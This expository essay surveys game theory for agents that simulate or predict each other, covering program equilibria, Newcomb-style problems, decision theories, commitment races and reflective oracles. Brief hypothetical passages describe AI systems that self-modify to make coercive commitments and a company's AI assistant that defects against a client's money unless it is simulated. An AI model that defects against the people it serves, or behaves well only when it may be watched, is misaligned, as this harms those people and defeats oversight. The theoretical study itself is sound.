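Fortnow proves a folk theorem for this model. In equilibrium, each player's program first compares the opponent's code with the code it expects. If they match, it plays its part of the agreed outcome. If not, it runs the opponent's program to the end and plays the action that is worst for the opponent. A deviating program earns 0 if it loops. If it halts, the punisher sees its action before choosing, so it earns at most the best payoff a player can guarantee when moving first.

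That minimum can be lower than Tennenholtz's. In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0. A player who privately tosses a coin during the game averages 1 against any opponent. But Fortnow's programs can't randomize while running, although players may choose at random which program to submit. The punisher simulates whichever program the deviator submitted and always wins, so the deviator gets 0. Under the theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, programs can come arbitrarily close to any average payoffs that give both players at least this minimum, including averages that need coordinated random choices. Each player must also be able to get more than the minimum in some outcome.

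Fortnow shows why the last requirement is necessary with the following game:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the players chose (U, L) and (D, R) with equal probability, Row's average payoff would be 1 and Column's would be 3. But U gives Row 1, its highest possible payoff, whatever Column does. Time spent reading Column's code can only lower Row's payoff, so Row does better by playing U at once. Column can then safely play L and get 5, and no equilibrium gives payoffs close to 1 and 3.

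Giving 0 for endless runs can also create an equilibrium where the original game has none. In Fortnow's game Largest Integer, two players each name a whole number. The larger number wins 100, and equal numbers win 50 each. Neither player can settle on a number, because the other could name a larger one. In the program version, each program outputs 1 if the opponent's code is as expected. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and outputs that program's number plus 1. A player who switches to a different program gets 0, because the new program either names the smaller number or runs forever. Both players therefore keep the expected programs and get almost 50.

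These equilibria still depend on exact text. As with the repaired simulator, two versions of Fortnow's program that differ by a space never halt against each other, so both players get 0. Two mismatched versions of CliqueBot would both defect, and each player would get 1 under Fortnow's payoffs. Discounting makes endless runs unattractive to the people who choose the programs, but it doesn't stop a run that has already started.

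A discount also avoids the abrupt cut-off of a budget. Fortnow points out that under a hard limit, an answer after 60 minutes may count as a success and one after 61 as a failure, whereas a discount makes the later answer only slightly less valuable. He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². On a computer that takes a billion steps a second, the payoff then falls by half in about 12 minutes.

In Fortnow's chess example, a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, so losing is better than playing forever. In ordinary game theory, only perfect play is an equilibrium. With the discount above, a win after about 77 minutes of calculation is worth less than resigning immediately, and searching the whole game would take far longer. Unless a much faster method exists, perfect play is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Fortnow expects players to search a few moves ahead and stop when further search isn't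 worth the time, but he doesn't prove it.

### Charging for computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) define a more general model, the Bayesian machine game. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which receives the player's private information and some random bits. A player's payoff depends on everyone's information, the machines' outputs and a measure of each machine's complexity, such as its running time, memory use or code length. By convention, a machine that never halts outputs a special symbol.

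In the basic model, the machines don't read each other's code, so no regress arises. The model is about how much calculation is worth doing. In one example, a player receives a large odd number and guesses whether it is prime. A correct guess earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. If calculation is free, the player should always work out the answer. If it isn't, the extra dollar isn't worth the effort for large enough numbers, and the player should give up at once.

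Penalising computation can also leave a game without any equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose 2 is deducted from a player's payoff for using a machine that makes random choices, and 1 for using any other machine. Whatever the opponent does, some single action earns at least as much as a random choice before the deduction, and has 1 less deducted. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one can do better by switching actions.

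Their second version doesn't penalize randomness directly, and it depends on halting. The first 10,000 steps carry no penalty, but later steps do. A machine can play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly 1/3 each by tossing a coin twice. It plays rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads, and it starts again after two tails. It halts with probability one, after 8/3 tosses on average, but no fixed number of tosses is enough for every run. Any machine that always stops within T tosses gives each action a probability of m/2ᵀ for some whole number m, which is never exactly 1/3.

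If one player's machine sometimes exceeds the free steps, the player can switch to a single action that does at least as well and stays within them. If both machines stay within the free steps, neither plays each action with probability exactly one third, so each player could win on average by always playing the best reply to the other's machine. In equilibrium both would therefore have to win on average, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. So this version has no equilibrium either.

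In practice the loss is tiny, because a machine can toss the coin at most 10,000 times and play rock if every toss is tails, and neither player could then gain more than a minute amount by switching. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) also reports that an exact equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising doesn't lower a player's payoff and all the relevant probabilities are computable. In the second version, long runs of coin tosses eventually lower the payoff, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

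Penalizing memory use can also support cooperation. If players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times, each ordinarily gains by defecting in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Pass show that tit for tat can be an equilibrium if using memory lowers a player's payoff, because a player needs extra memory to keep track of when to defect. If later payoffs count for less, the gain from defecting in the last round shrinks as the game gets longer. With their payoffs, that gain is 2 before discounting. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before and the extra memory lowers the payoff by 0.01, the memory isn't worth using in games longer than about 50 rounds.

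### A puzzle in which never deciding pays nothing

A payoff for endless calculation also comes up in *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of a puzzle by a user called pallas. A person, X, faces a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If X presses "sim", the computer simulates 1,000 identical copies of X, each in a situation that the copy can't distinguish from X's. The computers that the copies face don't run any further simulations. The payoffs are as follows:

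| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original X | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each simulated copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Everyone cares only about their own payoff, and all the copies choose as X does. The chooser doesn't know whether they are X or a copy.

The argument for pressing "sim" is that it pays 0.1 more whether the chooser is X or a copy. The argument for "not sim" compares average payoffs. If everyone presses "sim", there are 1,001 choosers, including one original, so the average payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.2. If X presses "not sim", no copies exist, so the only chooser is X, who gets 0.9. A commenter replied that pressing "sim" lowers only the chooser's expectation and leaves the original no worse off, just as destroying the evidence for global warming wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely.

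Another commenter suspected a disguised halting problem. To simulate X, the computer has to simulate X's attempt to predict the computer. The best button also depends on the chance of being a copy, which depends on the button. The reply was that the chooser can calculate the expected payoff assuming "sim", then assuming "not sim", and pick the button with the larger payoff. X already knows the computer's rules and has no reason to simulate it. This method takes two short calculations, so it halts whichever argument about the chances is right.

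The commenter who first answered the halting objection assumed that never reaching a decision is worth 0, and suggested that "perhaps for this reason" his own decision procedure terminates quickly. He doubted that the exact number mattered, and it doesn't as long as it is below 0.1, the lowest payoff for pressing a button. If never deciding were worth more than 1, X would do best never to press either button.

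But a payoff of 0 can't make a procedure halt. A procedure stuck in an endless calculation never reaches a step where it compares 0 with 0.1. The payoff can only influence the earlier choice of a procedure, as in Fortnow's model, where players choose the programs. The commenter's reason therefore holds if he, or whatever shaped his way of deciding, avoided endless deliberation because of its low payoff. His procedure halts in this puzzle because it has only two cases to consider, and it would halt just as quickly if the payoff for never deciding were 100.

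Choosing a procedure that halts also has a drawback. A commenter pointed out that X can't recognise every endless line of reasoning in advance, and that avoiding anything that resembles one would also rule out many that would have finished. Another suggested a five-second limit, enforced by decapitation. The first commenter objected that the limit changes the question from which button is best to which button is best when some kinds of analysis are forbidden.

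## Agents that gain by finishing first

A limit on deliberation is usually a disadvantage to an agent, because further calculation might have led to a better choice. But when someone else is predicting the agent, calculating more can leave it worse off. The standard example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem in 1960, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with first publishing it, in 1969.

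A person can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a highly accurate predictor has already predicted that the person will take B alone, and nothing otherwise.

| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, and the choice can't change what is already in B. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take B alone average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000. Taking B alone has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Newcomb would have taken only B, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), which quotes his reason as "why fight a God-like being?"

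One way to predict people is to watch copies of them decide. Lewis (1979) described a version of Newcomb's problem in which a person gets the million if and only if their replica leaves its thousand. This version resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies. Scott Aaronson suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that any reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person.

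*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a chooser who knows that the predictor works by simulation, and who might therefore be the simulated copy. It sets out the payoffs for the real and the simulated participant. Suppose the chooser is equally likely to be either, and cares only about the real participant's money. Compared with taking both boxes, taking B alone loses $1,000 if the chooser is real and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if the chooser is simulated, an average gain of $499,500.

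### When the agent simulates the predictor

A predictor doesn't need a copy of an agent that is simple enough to reason about. For example, anyone can predict what the program "take B alone" will do by reading it. Gary Drescher used this possibility in a problem called "agent simulates predictor", which users of the forum LessWrong have discussed since 2011. In this problem, the agent has enough computing power to run its predictor to the end. The predictor can't run the agent but can prove things about it.

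Suppose the agent runs the predictor, learns what is in B, and then chooses whatever pays more. If B is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If B is empty, it pays $1,000 instead of $0. The agent therefore takes both boxes either way. The predictor can work this out from the same two comparisons, so it leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. The program "take B alone" would have got $1,000,000 with almost no computation.

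The agent and the predictor both halt because only the agent runs the other's program. The predictor relies on a short proof about the agent. If it simulated the agent instead, neither would halt.

An agent that makes no random draws has four possible ways of responding to what it learns:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Correct prediction | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes both | takes both | both boxes | $1,000 |
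| takes B alone | takes B alone | B alone | $1,000,000 |
| takes B alone | takes both | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| takes both | takes B alone | none | $1,001,000 or $0 |

An agent that takes B alone only when B is full allows two consistent outcomes, as two plain simulators do. An agent that takes both boxes only when B is full is the defier in another setting. If the predictor leaves B empty whenever it can't reach a conclusion, the defier takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

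### Longer searches and stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, and finally to $0. It takes the first action it finds such a proof for. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. One side searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), while the other searches only proofs up to a length limit but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true.

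If the agent uses ZFC, it takes B alone and gets the million. Its search is limited, so PA can prove what it does by following the search to the end. ZFC can therefore prove that the agent takes B alone exactly when PA proves that it does. The predictor fills B in exactly those cases, so taking both boxes can't lead to $1,001,000. The first proof the agent finds is that taking B alone leads to $1,000,000.

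If the agent and the predictor swap proof systems, the agent can follow the predictor's limited search and prove in PA whether B is full. Either way, the first proof it finds leads it to take both boxes. The predictor can prove this quickly in ZFC, so it leaves B empty.

This version of the agent doesn't halt when run as a program. When B is empty, there is no proof that an action yields $1,001,000, so the agent's first search never ends. Its choice exists only as a fact of arithmetic, like the choice of a FairBot without a budget. A search budget large enough to follow the predictor's search would make the agent halt, and it should still take both boxes.

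A commenter on the essay thought taking both boxes might be right in this version, because PA can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The agent can work out the prediction but has no proof that it will be correct.

### Judging the choice or the procedure

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose by comparing what its possible actions would cause. The theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and the case for doing so seems even stronger once the agent has run the predictor, because the agent then knows that B is empty and is choosing between $1,000 and $0. A causal decision theorist can accept that "take B alone" earns more and still hold that the predictor is rewarding a bad choice. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argued that the usual arguments are incomplete unless they account for how the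 predictor works, and that completing them supports a form of causal decision theory.

Others judge the whole procedure that leads to the choice. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that an agent that could rewrite itself and expected such problems would soon become one that doesn't lose by being "rational". A policy is a rule for what to do after each thing the agent might learn. Updateless decision theory, another proposal from LessWrong, recommends the policy that looks best before the agent learns anything, which here is to take B alone whatever it learns.

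But the agents in the two formal versions were already meant to be updateless, and one of them still takes both boxes. It learns what is in B by calculation, just as it would by looking inside. To do better, an agent would have to ignore some of its own conclusions as well as its observations.

It is also unclear how such an agent should evaluate actions it won't take. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent supposes that its decision procedure returns each action in turn and compares the outcomes. If the procedure returns "both boxes", the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood to evaluate "B alone". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probability of an outcome under such a supposition. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes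 B alone, since such agents are possible.

Some people reject the problem as unfair. No decision theory can do well against a predictor that punishes everyone who uses that theory. Defenders of Newcomb's problem reply that its predictor responds only to the agent's choice, not to how the agent reaches it. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* doubts that this defence applies here, because the predictor may fail when the agent's algorithm is too complicated. A commenter answered that in a long series of such problems, the predictor could learn from earlier rounds, so that only the agent's policy would matter. Another pointed out that the problem came from an attempt to model bargaining, so agents may have to deal with it whether or not it is fair.

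### Choosing a policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) divides the decision into two stages. The agent first briefly runs a logical inductor, which estimates probabilities for statements it hasn't proved. The agent uses these rough estimates to choose a policy, then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to what it learns.

Suppose the agent has a million steps and the predictor has 10,000. If the agent chooses its policy within 1,000 steps, the predictor can repeat that part of the calculation and respond to the policy. The agent therefore does best with a policy of taking B alone. It may discover the prediction during the remaining steps, but the policy doesn't use this information.

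The agent can also exploit a tolerant predictor. If the predictor fills B whenever it expects at least a 95% chance that the agent will take B alone, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time. This raises its average payoff by almost $50.

Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't determine how long the first stage should last. If the stage is too short, the estimates may be nonsense and the agent may choose a foolish policy. If it is too long, the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses. In a comment on the essay, Martín Soto argued that no general rule can solve this, because an agent would have to know what information to avoid before it had thought enough to find out.

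Choosing early helps here only because the predictor can follow the choice. In the next table, the predictor fills B only if it finds a short proof that the program takes B alone.

| Program | When it halts | Can the predictor foresee what it does? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | at once | yes | $1,000,000 |
| Count to a billion, then take B alone | late | yes | $1,000,000 |
| Run the predictor, then take whatever pays more | late | yes | $1,000 |
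| Take B alone, but with code too opaque for a short proof | early | no | $0 |
| Toss a coin between the two choices | at once | no | $500 on average |
| Count forever | never | yes | nothing |

A program's running time doesn't determine how hard it is to predict. A program can count to a billion and still be easy to predict, and even one that never halts can be perfectly predictable. To get the million, a program must halt and take only B, and the predictor must be able to establish in time that it will.

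### Chicken between programs

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no stake in what the agent does. In the game of Chicken, both sides do. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Row dares | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

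Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. Suppose each driver submits one of three programs. "Always dare" and "always swerve" halt at once. The third, the responder, runs its opponent's program and plays the best reply to the result. If two responders meet, they run each other forever and neither swerves, so the table lists this as a crash.

| | Always dare | Always swerve | Responder |
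|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Always swerve | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Responder | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The responder gives the best reply whenever it halts, but it gets only 2 against "always dare", which gets 4 without any calculation. The advantage disappears if both drivers submit "always dare", because they crash and get 1 each.

The ability to read code can make Chicken more dangerous. If the drivers choose their actions directly, there is an equilibrium in which each dares half the time. They crash in 25% of games, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5. If they instead choose among the three programs, there is an equilibrium in which each submits "always dare" 60% of the time and each of the other two programs 20% of the time. They then crash in 40% of games, counting endless runs as crashes, and each gets an average payoff of only 2.2.

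In Chicken, halting early matters only if the opponent stops waiting. A program that counts to a billion before daring still beats the responder, which waits for the program's output and then swerves. But if the responder stops waiting after 1,000 steps and dares by default, the slow program's output comes too late, and both drivers crash.

### Agents that condition on each other

Two drivers who know that they reason identically can avoid crashing. They expect to make the same choice, so each swerves, because each gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if both dare. Yudkowsky used the same kind of symmetry to argue that two agents using his theory would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

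Yudkowsky's theory works when the other agent's decision depends only on the first agent's choice, as in Newcomb's problem, or when symmetry reduces the problem to that form. In other cases, each agent may want to respond to how the other would respond. The first might cooperate only if the second would cooperate exactly when the first does, and defect against any agent that cooperates unconditionally. The second might apply a similar condition to the first. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no general way to resolve this regress without symmetry.

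He described a related problem that the economist Robin Hanson had shown him. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer an eighth each to the four agents left out and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority gain, but another group can break up that majority in the same way, so no division is final unless something ends the bargaining. Commenters suggested that a time limit or a penalty for delay could end it.

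Conditional promises can also refer to each other endlessly. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) discusses games in which a player can commit to an action that depends on the other players' commitments. The set of possible commitments is recursive and may be infinite. Even so, two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach a stable agreement by each committing to cooperate if the other does. But each must reveal its commitment, or the code that carries it out, in a form the other can use.

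### Commitment races

An agent can avoid the regress by committing without waiting to learn what the other agent will do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this gives agents a reason to commit too soon. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, so others gain by threatening it before it has committed to resist. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do so, they crash.

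An agent commits first in this race if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed years earlier. Learning more helps an agent choose a good commitment, but it also exposes the agent to others' commitments, which it would then accommodate. Kokotajlo therefore expects such agents to commit while they know less than they should.

His example is two AI systems that rewrite themselves to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most each could get. Suppose they divide $100, but Column can use no more than $50. The Nash solution gives each $50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Row about $67 and Column about $33. If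 Row follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and Column follows Nash, each asks for an amount that it considers fair but the other considers bullying, so both are already committed to a fight.

The order of commitments can also decide whether a threat works. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives a three-player example in which one player's threat succeeds if that player commits first, but a third player can defeat it by committing before the others.

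*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) denies that capable agents need to hurry. An agent can take its time, provided that it commits before simulating the other side and doesn't calculate for so long that the other side can no longer simulate it. The essay also suggests commitments that limit the damage if two demands overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

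This limits the damage only when the demands are close to compatible. Two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two-thirds would destroy the whole pie. The essay's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by adding an exception that yields to opponents who committed without foreseeing it, so hasty commitments might be advantageous after all.

### Simulation in one direction

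The question of who commits first is simple if only one player can simulate the other. The simulated player never runs the simulator's program, so no regress arises, and the simulation ends if the simulated program halts. Kovařík and colleagues study versions of these games in which each simulation reduces the simulator's payoff.

In the main example, Alice can trust a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000 with an AI assistant. If Bobble's AI cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither side gains or loses anything. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she walks away.

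Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, and the AI can't tell when it is in a simulation. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

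Alice simulates five times in six when simulation costs between zero and $20,000, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Making simulation cheaper within this range lowers Bobble's rate of defection, to 1% at a cost of $1,000, but doesn't lead Alice to simulate more. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive and Alice walks away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that sufficiently cheap simulation can make both players better off whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the option to simulate can't hurt the simulator or help the simulated player. In other games, it can hurt the simulator even when it is free. The simulator is Row in this example:

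| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for Column whatever Row plays, so Row plays D and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate, Column can play R, knowing that Row will observe this and reply with U. This lowers Row's payoff from 2 to 1 and raises Column's from 1 to 2. As in Drescher's problem, Row does worse because the other side can count on Row to learn its decision and respond to it.

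The same thing happens in Chicken if Row is paid to simulate and therefore always does. Column dares, Row swerves, and Row gets 2 plus the payment. Unless the payment is large, Row would prefer the equilibrium in which Column swerves, or the one in which both dare half the time. In the Battle of the Sexes, simulation may help Row. Two players who choose at random often pick different activities and average only 2/3 each. If Row simulates Column, they always meet, and Row gets at least 1.

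Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them then puts their profit in a savings account protected by a four-letter password they choose. The partner could steal the money by guessing the password, but has only one chance in 456,976 of being right and would go to jail for a wrong guess. If the partner could easily simulate the person who chose the password, the simulation would reveal it. That person would expect the theft and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

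## Reasoners that complete the regress instead of cutting it

Budgets, random stops and early commitments all end a chain of predictions before it is complete. Some theorists have instead described players who can take the whole chain into account. These theorists do not require that an ordinary program be able to produce the predictions, because they want to describe ideal players rather than build them.

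Game theory usually assumes ideal players, but Binmore had concluded that no machine can be one. Standard descriptions of a game also list the players separately from everything else, although real players are physical objects. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) try to save the assumption of ideal players while treating them like any other part of the world. They wanted an agent that can reason perfectly even when its surroundings include other agents of the same kind.

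The agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can always answer. A halting oracle, for example, would correctly report whether any ordinary program halts. If both players had one, each could predict any ordinary program but not the other player, who also consults the oracle. They therefore need an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult that same oracle.

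### Answering at random on the boundary

The machines in this model can toss coins, consult the oracle, and output 0 or 1. A question to the oracle names a machine and a fraction p, and asks whether the machine outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every machine that halts with probability one:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
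- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random if necessary.

The oracle makes a fresh random draw each time a machine asks. The third rule matters for machines like this one:

```
ask the oracle whether my_code outputs 1 with probability above 1/2
if yes: output 0
if no: output 1
```

If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules permit random answers at that probability. No other probability of answering yes is consistent with the rules.

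### Matching pennies with an oracle

Suppose the players in matching pennies, where Row wants the sides to match, submit these programs:

```
Row:    ask the oracle whether Column's program shows heads with probability above 1/2
        if yes: show heads, else show tails

Column: ask the oracle whether Row's program shows heads with probability above 1/2
        if yes: show tails, else show heads
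```

These programs are the matching simulator and the defier with each simulation replaced by a question. The simulating versions run each other forever, but each of these programs halts after one question.

Let r be the probability that Row shows heads, and c the probability that Column does. If c is above 1/2, the oracle answers yes to Row, who shows heads, so r = 1. It then also answers yes to Column, who shows tails, so c = 0, a contradiction. If c is below 1/2, Row always shows tails, so Column always shows heads and c = 1, another contradiction. So c is 1/2. For Column to show heads half the time, the oracle must answer Column at random, which the rules permit only if r is also 1/2.

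Each player therefore wins half the time, and their strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither program tosses a coin, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

The same method works in other games. For a player with two actions, 0 and 1, and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let u₀ and u₁ be the expected payoffs of the actions, given how the others behave. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a test machine that outputs 1 with probability

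(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The oracle answers at random only when both actions are equally good, so the player always makes a best reply. If every player does this, they play a Nash equilibrium. A player with more actions can compare them one at a time with the best so far.

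In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leads both players to defect. After scaling, D's payoff is always 1/4 higher than C's, so a test of D against C outputs 1 with probability 5/8 and the oracle must answer yes. Both players get 0, whereas two copies of bounded FairBot, which halt within a fixed budget, get 2 each. The players using the oracle do worse because they are causal decision theorists and hold the other player's behaviour fixed.

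Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players may go to the board game, both may hike, or both may choose at random, depending on the oracle. Hu and Kaneko's players could not decide between the two activities, but here the oracle's answers settle the choice. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one the players have.

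### Why consistent answers exist

The answers have to be consistent for infinitely many machines at once, including machines that make queries about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such answers exist.

The machine that contradicts the oracle is a small example. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The correct answer is then yes if x is below 1/2 and no if x is above 1/2, so a graph of the correct probability of yes against x drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2. An answer is consistent when the correct probability equals x, which happens where the graph meets the diagonal. The rules allow any probability at x = 1/2, so the graph includes a vertical line there, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2. If the rules allowed only yes or no, the graph would jump over the diagonal without meeting it.

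A proposal assigns every question a probability of yes. It determines how every machine behaves, and so which answers are correct. For each question, either the correct probability of yes is 1, or it is 0, or any probability from 0 to 1 is correct. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one proposal is correct for the behaviour it produces, and such a proposal is called a reflective oracle.

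The proof doesn't give a way to find the oracle, but finding consistent answers to a finite list of questions is easier. Suppose the machines query the oracle only with questions on the list, and each machine makes at most B queries. Fallenstein and colleagues turn n such questions into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, and the game's Nash equilibria give consistent answers. The two questions in matching pennies give a six-player game, which any method of finding Nash equilibria can solve.

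A stronger definition covers machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle picks a value q between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers as if the machine output 1 with probability q, which divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Rubinstein's default actions also fill in for machines that never halt, but they require a referee who can recognise endless runs. The oracle's answers, by contrast, give no general way to find out which machines halt. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

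### Guesses that eventually settle

No halting program can take the oracle's place. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers yes to any question. One could then write a machine that calculates this probability for the question "does this machine output 1 with probability above 1/2?", outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and outputs 1 otherwise. This machine always halts and makes no random draws, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 0 or 1. The calculation is accurate enough to distinguish these cases, so the machine does the opposite of what the oracle answers, which is a contradiction.

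The argument also covers programs that toss coins and halt with probability one. Anyone could calculate their answer probabilities by following every sequence of tosses until the unfinished ones have a small enough total probability. A machine that does this calculation can reliably act so that the calculated probability is wrong. It can't do the same by querying the oracle, because the oracle's answer is random and the machine can't foresee it.

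Some reflective oracles are still limit-computable, which is a weaker property than being computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to it. The halting problem is also limit-computable. To guess whether a program halts, a second program can run it and guess "runs forever" until it stops, then switch to "halts". The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but as long as it remains "runs forever", nobody can be sure that it is final.

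Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable reflective oracle by trial and error. At stage k, their search has a list of approximate answers to the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps each and checks whether their outputs contradict the answers. If they don't, it tries to extend the list to one more question. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier list. Each stage has only finitely many possible lists, so the search eventually settles on one for each stage, and these final lists converge to a reflective oracle.

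Someone who stops the search gets an answer at once, but doesn't know how good it is. No general method can recognise when the lists have become final, because it would turn the search into a halting program for the oracle, which can't exist.

### Learning about equally powerful opponents

The players so far have known each other's programs, but reflective oracles also helped solve a problem about players who have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs after each round, and choose the best reply to those beliefs. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

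A large class of strategies that meets this condition is hard to find, because the class must also contain the best replies of players who are uncertain which of its strategies they face. One small class works in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of its strategies cooperates until a chosen round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. According to Leike and colleagues, this is no longer true if tit for tat is added.

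Learners usually have to be more powerful than whatever they learn about. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes this difficulty for Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program as a possible source of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs never return a prediction, so no program can calculate the combined forecast to a chosen accuracy. Giving all the programs a halting oracle does not solve the problem, because the new forecaster then needs a stronger oracle than theirs.

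A reflective oracle fills in the missing probabilities of machines that may not halt. A machine with the oracle can then combine the forecasts of all such machines, including itself. For each machine, the combined forecaster gives every sequence of events at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the machine gives it. If the fraction is 1/1,000, no evidence can favour that machine's forecasts over the combined forecasts by more than 1,000 to 1.

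Leike and colleagues used this to construct a class that contains every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, along with the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this earlier work had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. The new proof also drops the earlier paper's condition that players must know that the others learn in the same way. Leike and Taylor contributed to both papers.

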